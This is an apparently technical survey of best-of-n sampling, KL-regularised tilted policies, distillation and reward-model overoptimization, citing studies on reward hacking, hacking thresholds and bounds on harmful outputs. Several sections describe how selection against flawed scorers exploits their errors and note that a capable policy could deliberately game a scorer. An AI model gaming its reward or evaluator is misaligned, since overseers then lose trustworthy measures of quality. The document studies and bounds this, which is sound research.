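One research program is built on the link between divergence and effort. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) sets out a theory of agents that cannot examine every option. It gives the example of someone looking for a long straw in a huge, disordered pile. With ten straws, they would measure them all, but with ten million, it is sensible to pull out straws at random until one is long enough.

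They ask what such a search should cost and impose three requirements. The cost depends only on the probability that a random draw hits the target. A less probable target costs more. And if someone first narrows the options to a smaller set and then narrows that set further, the two costs add up to the cost of doing it all at once. Only a logarithm meets these requirements, so the cost is

(1/α) · log(1/P), which equals (1/α) · log(expected number of draws),

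where P is the probability of a hit and α sets the units. When the agent moves from one probability distribution over options to another, the same reasoning gives a cost of KL/α. A bounded agent then chooses the distribution q that maximizes

expected utility − (1/α) · KL(q ‖ p),

where p describes its choices before deliberation. At α = 0 it stays with p, and as α grows it approaches the best option available.

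Ortega and colleagues model an agent that just tries to maximize utility until something interrupts it at a moment it can't foresee. To an outside observer, its choice looks like a deliberate compromise between utility and effort. They argue against having the agent subtract the time spent thinking from the value of the result, because working out this difference is itself a decision problem, usually a harder one, and would take time that also had to be subtracted.

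In the simulation, the agent had a million options. The number it inspected before accepting one grew roughly in proportion to α, while each further increase in effort produced a smaller gain in utility. The total number of options did not affect the effort as long as good ones stayed equally common. Splitting every option into a thousand variants also leaves the effort unchanged, which is an advantage over counting the nodes of a search tree.

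The formula that predicts computation from divergence has a weak point: it assumes that options come in no useful order and that one draw gives no information about the next. Real problems do have structure, and methods such as alpha-beta pruning and stepwise selection exploit it. An early statement of the theory, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), left the connection to time and memory requirements for future work. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) uses KL divergence as a proxy for any resource, on the grounds that every resource must increase with the information an agent processes. This is reasonable for a fixed method, since more drafts mean more divergence and more computation. But divergence is no guide to which of two methods uses more computation, as the fifty-step system shows.

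### The tilted policy

The distribution that solves the bounded agent's problem is the tilted policy,

p*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where r is the score, λ is 1/α and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A short rearrangement shows why it is optimal. For any policy q,

E_q[r] − λ · KL(q ‖ p) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(q ‖ p*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q is the tilted policy. So no other policy with the same divergence from the base policy as the tilted policy has a higher expected score. The tilted policy is also the target of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximizes reward minus a KL penalty.

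Sampling from it is harder. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) points out that choosing even the next token correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation. Rejection sampling avoids the sum but requires knowing the highest attainable score. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and α is 10, it takes about 10 drafts on average. The resulting policy has an average score of 0.90 and a divergence of 1.30 nats, so e^KL is only 3.7. The log of the average number of drafts exceeds the divergence by one nat, as it does for best-of-n when n is large.

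Soft best-of-n comes close without knowing the highest score. It draws n drafts and then picks one at random, with odds proportional to exp(r/λ). This amounts to importance sampling followed by a draw from the weighted drafts. A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives an unselected draft. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, its distance from the tilted policy is at most

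(1/n) · sinh²(1/(2λ)) nats,

averaged over the tilted policy's outputs. With λ = 0.1, this bound asks for about 55,000 drafts to get within 0.1 nats. A sharper form of the bound uses the actual spread of the weights, and for uniform scores it brings the requirement down to about 40. The worst case is so much worse because the one excellent output may be very rare.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

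Whether plain best-of-n wastes divergence depends on how gain is measured. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three outputs, whose base probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5% and whose scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The best of ten drafts has an average score of 0.42 and a divergence of 1.23 nats. A tilted policy reaches the same average score with a divergence of only 0.76 nats. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the drafts, so it raises the middle output from 20% to 54% despite its low score. Almost all the probability that the tilted policy moves goes to the best output.

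When gain is measured by win rate, best-of-n is nearly optimal for its divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the policy with the highest win rate at each level of divergence. It is the tilted policy that uses a draft's quantile as its score. The gap is largest at two drafts, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy with the same divergence wins 67.6%. At four drafts, the gap is about 0.4 points. The result assumes continuous scores, so it doesn't apply to a test suite or to questions with one-word answers.

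Best-of-n is also exactly optimal for a slightly different goal. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) note that tilting the base policy with log u as the score and 1/(n − 1) as the penalty gives the best-of-n density, which is proportional to u^(n−1) at quantile u. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so this goal puts more weight on avoiding bad drafts than on finding outstanding ones. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this makes best-of-n less prone to reward hacking than standard reinforcement learning.

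Khalaf and colleagues get closer still to the optimum by making the number of drafts random. Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and returns the best of that many drafts. Averaging the densities n·u^(n−1) over the random n gives

(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1)),

which is almost an exponential in u, as the tilted policy is. At equal average score, its divergence exceeds the tilted policy's by at most 0.007 nats. This holds for uniform scores, and the paper argues that one can always make them uniform by replacing them with quantiles. That changes the goal, though. Best-of-Poisson still uses only the order of the drafts, so in the example with three outputs it would favor the middle one much as best-of-n does.

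The exponential rule also appears in a result about long outputs. Under simplifying assumptions about the model and the reward, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, as outputs get longer, best-of-n with n = e^Δ drafts behaves like the optimal policy that diverges from the base policy by at most Δ nats. For methods that choose among complete drafts, divergence and the logarithm of computation are therefore nearly interchangeable.

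### Computation that leaves the divergence where it is

Random scorers and duplicate candidates waste drafts without adding divergence. Those are faults, but a system can also be designed to use more computation without adding divergence.

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, fix the tilted policy in advance and spend extra computation on approximating it better. Their method, QAlign, starts with one complete answer, then repeatedly picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the rewards of the two versions. A higher-reward version usually replaces the old one, and a lower-reward version sometimes does, with a probability that shrinks as the loss in reward grows. The constant Z cancels out of the comparison, so the method needs only the reward model and the ability to continue a text. After enough rounds, the successive answers follow the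 tilted policy.

Running QAlign ten times longer makes its samples more faithful to a fixed target. Best-of-n has no fixed target. Faria and Smith show, under strong assumptions including roughly normally distributed scores, that its output resembles a tilted policy whose λ falls as n grows. By their formula, λ is about 0.46 standard deviations of the score at 64 drafts and 0.24 at 60,000. Adding drafts, unlike adding rounds to QAlign, therefore moves the output further from the base policy, which matters when the scorer has flaws.

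However, QAlign doesn't return a random sample from its chain. For questions with definite answers, it returns the most common answer, and the divergence of the samples doesn't include this further selection step.

### Moving the computation into training

Distilling best-of-n into a model's weights produces the opposite mismatch, a large divergence with hardly any computation at inference.

Sessa and colleagues treat this as matching two distributions, and train the model to minimize a mixture of the two directions of KL divergence between it and the best-of-n distribution. The first direction averages over best-of-n's outputs and penalizes the model for missing any of them. The second averages over the model's own outputs and penalizes it for those that best-of-n would rarely return. On a summarization task with n = 8, an even mixture kept both divergences low. It also raised the quantiles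 of the model's scores about as much as the second direction alone did, while the first direction alone raised them less.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses only the second direction. In its experiments on controlled generation and summarization, best-of-n performed best and the distilled model came closest to it, ahead of a model trained with the usual KL-penalized objective.

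Distillation saves computation overall only if the model writes enough answers afterward. If the training run uses as much computation as 6.3 million drafts and the distilled model replaces best-of-64, each answer saves 63 drafts, so the savings equal the training computation after 100,000 answers.

Imitation is never perfect, and the resulting divergence can be hard to measure. Gui and colleagues found that training on only the winning drafts gave a marginal improvement, so they added the losing drafts as examples to move away from. They also found that the estimated divergence of various trained models was a poor guide to changes a reader would notice. Response length in particular varied widely among models, but the estimates did not reflect this. Divergence is easier to measure for best-of-n because it can be calculated from n when outputs are varied.

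### Choosing the base policy

Treating the distilled model as the new base policy resets the divergence to zero, and Sessa and colleagues build a training method on this reset. Taking the best of n drafts, each of which is already the best of n, is the same as taking the best of n² drafts. One can therefore reach best-of-1,024 by distilling best-of-2 ten times, using each result as the next base policy. Distilling best-of-1,024 directly would require far more drafts.

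If every step succeeded perfectly, each round's model would diverge from the previous one by 0.19 nats, which sums to 1.93 nats over ten rounds. The final model, however, would diverge from the original by 5.93 nats. The sum falls short because each round is measured against a different model, and the chain rule that applies to the steps of a single output doesn't apply to rounds of training. A developer who approved every round because it moved the model by less than a fifth of a nat would miss two-thirds of the total divergence. Selection bits do add here, at one per round for a total of ten, although no selection happens at inference.

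AlphaGo Zero followed a similar cycle. Its designers trained the network to predict the moves that search had chosen, then ran the search again with the improved network. A move might show almost no optimization when measured against the final network's prior, even though that prior was trained on the results of millions of earlier searches.

The right baseline depends on the question. The deployed model is the natural base policy for predicting the effect of an extra 64 drafts, while a fixed, earlier model is better for measuring how far the finished system has moved from that starting point. Reporting both would let a reader distinguish a system that searches hard from one that no longer needs much search to get similar results.

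### Search that happens inside the model

Some systems don't produce a countable list of candidates. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before its answer, including failed attempts, corrections and restarts. This resembles a search, but the system returns the only output it draws, so n is 1 and the selection bits are zero. If the reasoning model is also the base policy, the KL divergence is zero too.

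One remedy is to take the same model's answers without reasoning as the default. Suppose it answers a question correctly 5% of the time when it must reply at once and 80% of the time after reasoning. Counting only whether the answer is right, the divergence is 1.9 nats. This measures the improvement from reasoning but not the computation used, since a model could write ten times as much for the same gain.

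Chess is a more extreme case. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter network on ten million games annotated by the chess program Stockfish. The network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without examining any later position. It reached a rating of 2895 against human players in fast games on Lichess. Choosing among the legal moves takes at most about five bits of selection, as it would for a much weaker program. The network's strength comes from its value estimates, which it learned through training that compressed Stockfish's searches into its weights.

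A network may also carry out something like a search within a single evaluation. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. When they altered the network's internal activity at the square that a good line of play would reach two turns later, its choice of the current move suffered unusually badly. A simple classifier could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal state, with 92% accuracy. The positions all had a clear best line, and the experiments don't show how many alternatives the network considered or whether it ranked them. But they do show that counting visible candidates can miss real look-ahead. Measuring that look-ahead would require studying the network's internals, where none of the usual definitions of n or p obviously applies.

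### How many base samples one trained sample is worth

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has produced much better reasoning models. Since 2025 researchers have debated whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or mainly makes them solve on the first try problems that the base model could already solve given enough tries. In the terms used here, they disagree about whether matching the trained model by sampling from the base model would take a feasible number of samples.

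The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If the base model succeeds on a single problem 1% of the time and the trained model 50%, then one trained attempt is equivalent to 69 base attempts, because 69 attempts at 1% succeed about half the time. The smallest divergence that could produce this improvement is 1.6 nats, which the e^KL rule converts to only five attempts. The rule fails here because the log-ratio isn't concentrated. Correct outputs became 50 times as likely, while wrong ones, which still make up half of the total, became about half as likely.

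There may be no single exchange rate across many problems. For example, suppose a base model solves every problem 10% of the time. After training, it solves 60% of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 rises from 10% to 54%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all of them, while the trained model solves only 60% with any number of attempts.

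In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models. The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. They concluded that training had mostly concentrated probability on solutions the base models already had, and that the trained models had lost some others.

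*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) also supports this, using a method that requires no training. The method samples from the base model's distribution raised to a power, which makes likely texts more likely. This is a tilted policy whose score is the model's own log-probability, and the paper approximates it much as QAlign does, by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer. On the MATH500 problems, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8% correct, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On a programming benchmark, it did slightly better than the trained model. It generates several times as much text per answer, so here extra computation at inference achieved most of the gain from training.

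Critics replied that a large k overstates the base model's ability. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if another model judged both the reasoning and the answer correct. By that standard, the trained model kept its lead at large k. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and found some tasks where the base model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeded.

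These findings conflict less than they seem to. A language model gives almost any text some positive probability, so "could already produce" must mean "could produce within some number of attempts". A thousand attempts covers solutions with a base probability of about one in a thousand, or roughly seven nats of selection. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two, the base model will fail in any number of attempts a laboratory can practically run, and the solution will look like a new ability. A study that samples the base model a thousand times per problem and finds no new abilities has shown that, on those problems, training added few solutions that need more than seven nats of selection. Longer training on other tasks may well add more of them.

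## What happens to true quality as selection increases

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, as if the correct one could always be identified. A deployed system has to use a scorer to choose, and scorers make mistakes. Doubling n again therefore helps only if the benefit of better attempts outweighs the added risk of selecting a bad one that the scorer overrates.

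### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured true quality with a gold reward model instead of human judges. The 6-billion-parameter gold model came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training GPT-3 to follow instructions. The researchers used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of the results to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The base policies were GPT-3-series models, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The researchers optimized these policies against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded the gold model's score throughout.

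One prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? A single draft rambled about mussels. Of 10 drafts, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which is the right answer. The best of 100 by the same measure was about a tornado. It had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 versus 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 versus 0.48). The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

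That last score shows a weakness in the design, since most people would prefer the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not account for differences between the gold labels and what people want. Scores on single questions also vary erratically, as they do here, and a clear pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

### The fitted curves and their peak

The researchers plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. KL behaves like a squared distance, so for small changes, a change twice as large produces about four times the divergence. For best-of-n they computed it as log n − (n − 1)/n. With the base policy's average score set to zero, two curves fit the results well:

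best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

α and β depend on both the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

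The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at

d = α/2β,

where the KL divergence is α²/4β² and the gain over the base policy is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but by the fitted formula it is the position of the maximum.) The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, quality would peak at 4 nats, or about 147 drafts, and return to the base policy's level at 16 nats, or about 24 million drafts. At 1,000 drafts, the system would keep about 95% of the peak gain. If the fitted form holds, overshooting the peak number of drafts by a moderate factor wastes computation but lowers quality only slightly.

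For reinforcement learning, true quality peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The paper points out that the curve can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The two coefficients correspond to two ways in which a proxy can mislead. Suppose first that the proxy score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise. Each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

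Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

points of true reward. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. This effect, regressional Goodhart, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the proxy score's slope and α as a measure of it.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" mostly attributes the fall in true quality to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length when answers are already too long. The coefficient β mainly reflects errors of this kind.

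As proxies grew larger, β fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly, while for reinforcement learning one value of α fit all proxy sizes. The researchers could therefore predict the peak for a proxy of a new size. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, once there were more than about 2,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller one because it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same divergence. The position of the peak therefore seemed to depend mainly on the proxy, although the researchers tried only two policy sizes.

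### KL within one method and across methods

KL divergence ordered the runs well within any one method, with smooth trends and peaks at consistent places. It didn't work for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. At a divergence where best-of-n is already past its peak, reinforcement learning can still be improving the answers.

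Gao and colleagues' explanation is that best-of-n searches close to the base policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They conclude that KL is an inadequate measure of the amount of optimization and should not be used to compare different optimization algorithms.

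This matters for the measures discussed so far because KL divergence seemed a natural common measure for best-of-n, tree search and training. Two counterexamples in the paper show that the problem goes beyond PPO. A policy can diverge far from the base policy in ways unrelated to reward. If it learns to open every answer with a greeting that the base policy would use once in a billion answers, it diverges by more than 20 nats, but the answers are no better or worse. A small, well-targeted change can also have a large effect. If the base policy is evenly split on whether to run a command that deletes a database, always running it produces a divergence of only 0.69 nats.

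The two methods matched much more closely when compared by proxy score, which makes sense because both directly increase it. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy score at first to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. Because the scale of a proxy score is arbitrary, proxy scores can be used to compare two methods that share a scorer, but not to compare two scorers.

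Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged, so it affected true quality in the same way as stopping training early. This result may depend on the training settings.

They also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. In these experiments, selection found the scorer's mistakes by accident. A policy that understood the scorer could write drafts designed to exploit it, and the fitted curves might then no longer apply. This caveat matters more now than in 2022 because current models are far more capable than the GPT-3 series.

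### The hacking threshold

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve with one peak, but the fit doesn't prove that true quality can change direction only once. Khalaf and colleagues, who introduced Best-of-Poisson, tried to prove this for best-of-n and similar methods. Their theorem states that the average true reward either always moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. They define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising.

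To see why, let r(u) be the average true reward of drafts at quantile u of the proxy score. The winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), so the average true reward of the selected draft is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

If we treat n as continuous, integrating by parts and differentiating gives

f′(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) · u^n · log(1/u) du.

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of r, and the weights shift toward the top quantiles as n grows. If r rises up to some quantile and then falls, f starts to fall once the falling part outweighs the rising part. Adding drafts then shifts the weights further toward the falling part, so f can't turn back up.

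The theorem as published covers any bounded true reward, which is too general because the argument requires r to change direction at most once. Suppose drafts are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top thousandth, and worthless otherwise. The chance of returning a good draft is 40% with one draft, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000. A developer who stopped at 45 would wrongly conclude that further selection would not help.

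Where the condition holds, true reward follows one of four patterns. It rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The paper calls the last pattern reward grokking.

HedgeTune, the paper's method for finding the threshold, needs a sample of drafts with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and solves for the n at which f′(n) = 0, or equivalently

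∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The true scores can come from a stronger scorer that would take too much compute to run on every answer. After this calibration, the system needs only the proxy.

A hypothetical scorer shows how sensitive the threshold is. Suppose a draft at proxy-score percentile u, written as a fraction, has true reward r(u) = u − u^100, which rises until about the 95th percentile and then drops to zero at the top. Choosing the highest-scoring of n drafts gives an average true reward of n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100). This is 0.49 for one draft, 0.82 for ten (the peak), 0.59 for 64 and 0.09 for 1,000. If the exponent is k instead of 100, the best n is √k. Confining the scorer's errors to a region a hundred times smaller therefore raises the best n only tenfold, because the benefit of adding drafts shrinks as the risk grows.

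In the first of two tests of their methods, Khalaf and colleagues used an open 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to write 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except among its highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more drafts.

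The second setting followed the design of Gao and colleagues. The gold standard was a reward model called AlpacaRM. The proxies were 44-million-parameter models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where true reward rose and then fell, tuning n or the temperature reached that peak. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best setting was no selection.

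### Scorer error and coverage

HedgeTune requires true scores at the very top of the range, where data are scarce. A cruder guarantee needs only the scorer's average error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define ε² as the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over the base policy's drafts for a given prompt. Best-of-n makes no draft more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error over selected drafts is at most nε². The selected draft's true reward therefore falls short of its proxy reward by at most

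ε·√n

on average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.1 for 100 drafts. At 10,000 drafts the limit is 1, the whole range of the reward, and the guarantee is empty.

Writing few drafts keeps this error small but may leave no good answer in the pool. How many drafts are necessary depends on coverage, the average factor by which a good target policy raises the probability of its own outputs over the base policy. Its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of order 2. If the target is the base policy restricted to correct answers, coverage is simply 1/p, where p is the chance that one draft is correct. (Confusingly, a high value means that the base policy covers good answers poorly.)

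Huang and colleagues prove that for best-of-n the gap to the target policy is at most of the order of

C/n + ε·√n,

leaving out constants and logarithms, where C is the coverage. The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. They balance at n of about (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 137 drafts and a gap of about 0.23. They also construct cases in which the second term is unavoidable, so best-of-n really does get worse beyond some point.

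Other methods can achieve a smaller gap. In the same example, the best achievable gap is of the order of √C·ε, or 0.04. The paper's InferenceTimePessimism method reaches this rate. It samples from a policy that gives each draft a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and zero below it. These weights grow only linearly with the score, whereas the tilted policy's grow exponentially, so one overrated draft can't dominate. A separate setting controls how strongly the method selects. As with QAlign, extra drafts only bring the result closer to a fixed target, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as n increases.

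In experiments on mathematics and science questions, the new method was usually only slightly better than best-of-n, and the difference was often within the margin of error. One reason, according to the theory, is that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, because the average and the largest factor by which the target raises an output's probability are then both 1/p.

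### Right and wrong answers at the top of the scale

For questions with definite answers, one can study the scores of correct and incorrect drafts separately. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct draft and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one draft to two improves accuracy if a random correct draft usually outscores a random incorrect one. With many drafts, accuracy depends only on the extreme scores.

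Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ·√(2 log n), so the group with the wider spread eventually wins, even if its mean is lower. When correct drafts have the higher mean and incorrect ones the wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls toward zero. The two maxima are about equal at

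n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ].

This is an approximate crossover point, not the exact best n, and it is extremely sensitive to σ_w. If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, the crossover comes at about 268,000 drafts (18 bits) when σ_w is 1.2, but at about 260 drafts (8 bits) when σ_w is 1.3. If incorrect drafts have the narrower spread, there is no crossover.

Yano and colleagues used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 drafts for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. In one analysis, correct drafts had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. The scores of incorrect drafts often had the wider spread, and this combination leads to over-optimization.

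Their remedy works without knowing which drafts are correct. As drafts arrive, the system fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the curve for correct drafts, and stops once it has passed the estimated crossover, though never before 32 drafts. With a reward model that was often over-optimized, this improved accuracy and saved computation on the affected datasets. But if incorrect drafts have the higher mean and correct ones have the wider spread, the rule may stop even though accuracy would recover with more drafts.

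### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If most of the damage comes from responses unlike anything the reward model has learned to judge, a system could lower the scores of those responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using a method they call caution. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. Its predictions tend to be poor on unusual responses, and the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same kind of error as a bonus to encourage exploration.

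The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a reward model called OASST. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of elementary-school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder tasks. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at 512 drafts, the largest number they tried.

| Task | Reward model: peak | At 512 | With caution: peak | At 512 | Penalty alone: peak | At 512 |
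|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K. The paper describes accuracy as rising throughout, but its figures include a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the two harder tasks, the system did best when it returned the most familiar-looking response without using the reward model.

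Some of the penalty's benefit may come from enforcing the answer format. In one example from the paper, a long, step-by-step response to a question about laundry halved the wrong person's load and got 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it near the top of 1,000 responses, but caution moved it to near the bottom. The response also ignored the required format, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why it looked unfamiliar. Enforcing a format would help less on tasks where good answers can take many forms.

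### Scorers that run tests

A test suite that only passes or fails a program behaves differently, because it can't rank one passing program above another. Let s be the chance that at least one of n drafts passes, a the share of passing programs that are correct, and b the share of failing ones that are correct. The accuracy of the selected program is

b + s·(a − b).

More drafts raise s but don't change a or b. For a single problem, accuracy therefore keeps rising toward a, as long as passing programs are correct more often than failing ones. If 1% of drafts pass and half of those are correct, accuracy rises from 0.5% with one draft to about 24% with 64, and approaches 50% as the number of drafts grows.

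However, the share of users who receive a wrong program that passes every test rises just as fast. If these hidden bugs do more harm than obvious failures, selection can lower true quality from the second draft onward. Across a mix of problems, true quality can also peak and then decline, because the gains on easy problems come within a few drafts, while hard problems, where most passes may be false, keep adding hidden bugs long afterward.

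### How many bits a scorer supports

For a given scorer, base policy and set of prompts, the safe amount of selection is the base-2 logarithm of the hacking threshold, and somebody has to measure it against the true reward. Without that measurement, Huang and colleagues' error limit gives a conservative figure. If the selected draft's true reward may fall short of its score by at most τ on average, then n can be as large as (τ/ε)², which is

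2·log₂(τ/ε) bits.

A scorer error ε of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.1 allow 6.6 bits of selection, or about 100 drafts, and halving the error allows two more bits. This limit is often stricter than necessary. For example, a scorer that is perfect except for giving full marks to one worthless draft in 10,000 also has an ε of 0.01, but a set of 100 drafts would include one only about 1% of the time.

Neither figure applies to other scorers. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-n with 8,192 drafts, which is 13 bits of selection, using the same base policy with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy.

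| Scorer (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K, 4 for MATH and 6 for MMLU, so of OASST's two losses, only the one on GSM8K is clear. On GSM8K, 13 bits of selection made the answers worse with one scorer and much better with another. Bits measure how far into the top of a scorer's ranking the system reaches, and scorers differ in which answers they rank highest.

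Other systems can reach the limit much sooner. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot controllers that sample several short sequences of actions and use a verifier to predict which will be safe and make progress. In one test, going from 5 candidates to 50 raised the verifier's score but lowered the reward computed by an accurate simulator, so more selection stopped helping before 50 candidates, or 5.6 bits. In training, the limit also depends on the scorer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a weak verifier peaked at step 200, while one trained with a stronger verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint.

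A safe number of bits can also become unsafe when the scorer stays the same. Suppose calibration puts the threshold at 64 drafts, or six bits, and a developer then distills best-of-64 into the model. Each draft from the new model is already equivalent to the best of 64 from the original, so choosing the better of two is equivalent to best-of-128. That is past the threshold, so the new base policy has no safe bits left.

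## Bounds on harm: what log n limits and what KL divergence does not

A system's answers can be good on average even if one in a million does serious damage, for example by giving a command that wipes a company's files. The number of drafts limits how much more likely selection can make such an output, whichever scorer is used.

Best-of-n makes any single output at most n times as likely, and the same argument covers a whole set of outputs E, such as all those that contain a destructive command. Let p be the chance that a single draft from the base policy falls in E. The returned draft can be in E only if at least one of the n drafts is:

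P(returned output is in E) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n·p.

The bound holds however the scorer ranks the drafts. Even if an attacker wrote a scorer that picks a harmful draft whenever there is one, the probability of harm would rise at most n-fold. The bound also covers damage during scoring. If a test suite runs all n programs, the chance that any of them is harmful is still at most n·p.

The argument extends to harms of different sizes. If harm is never negative, the returned draft's harm is at most the total harm of all n drafts, so its expected harm is at most n times that of an ordinary draft.

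### A one-in-a-million output under two limits

Suppose the base policy produces the destructive command once in a million drafts. Best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, or 0.0064% of the time. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.17 nats from the base policy, but a different policy within 3.17 nats can return the command 27% of the time.

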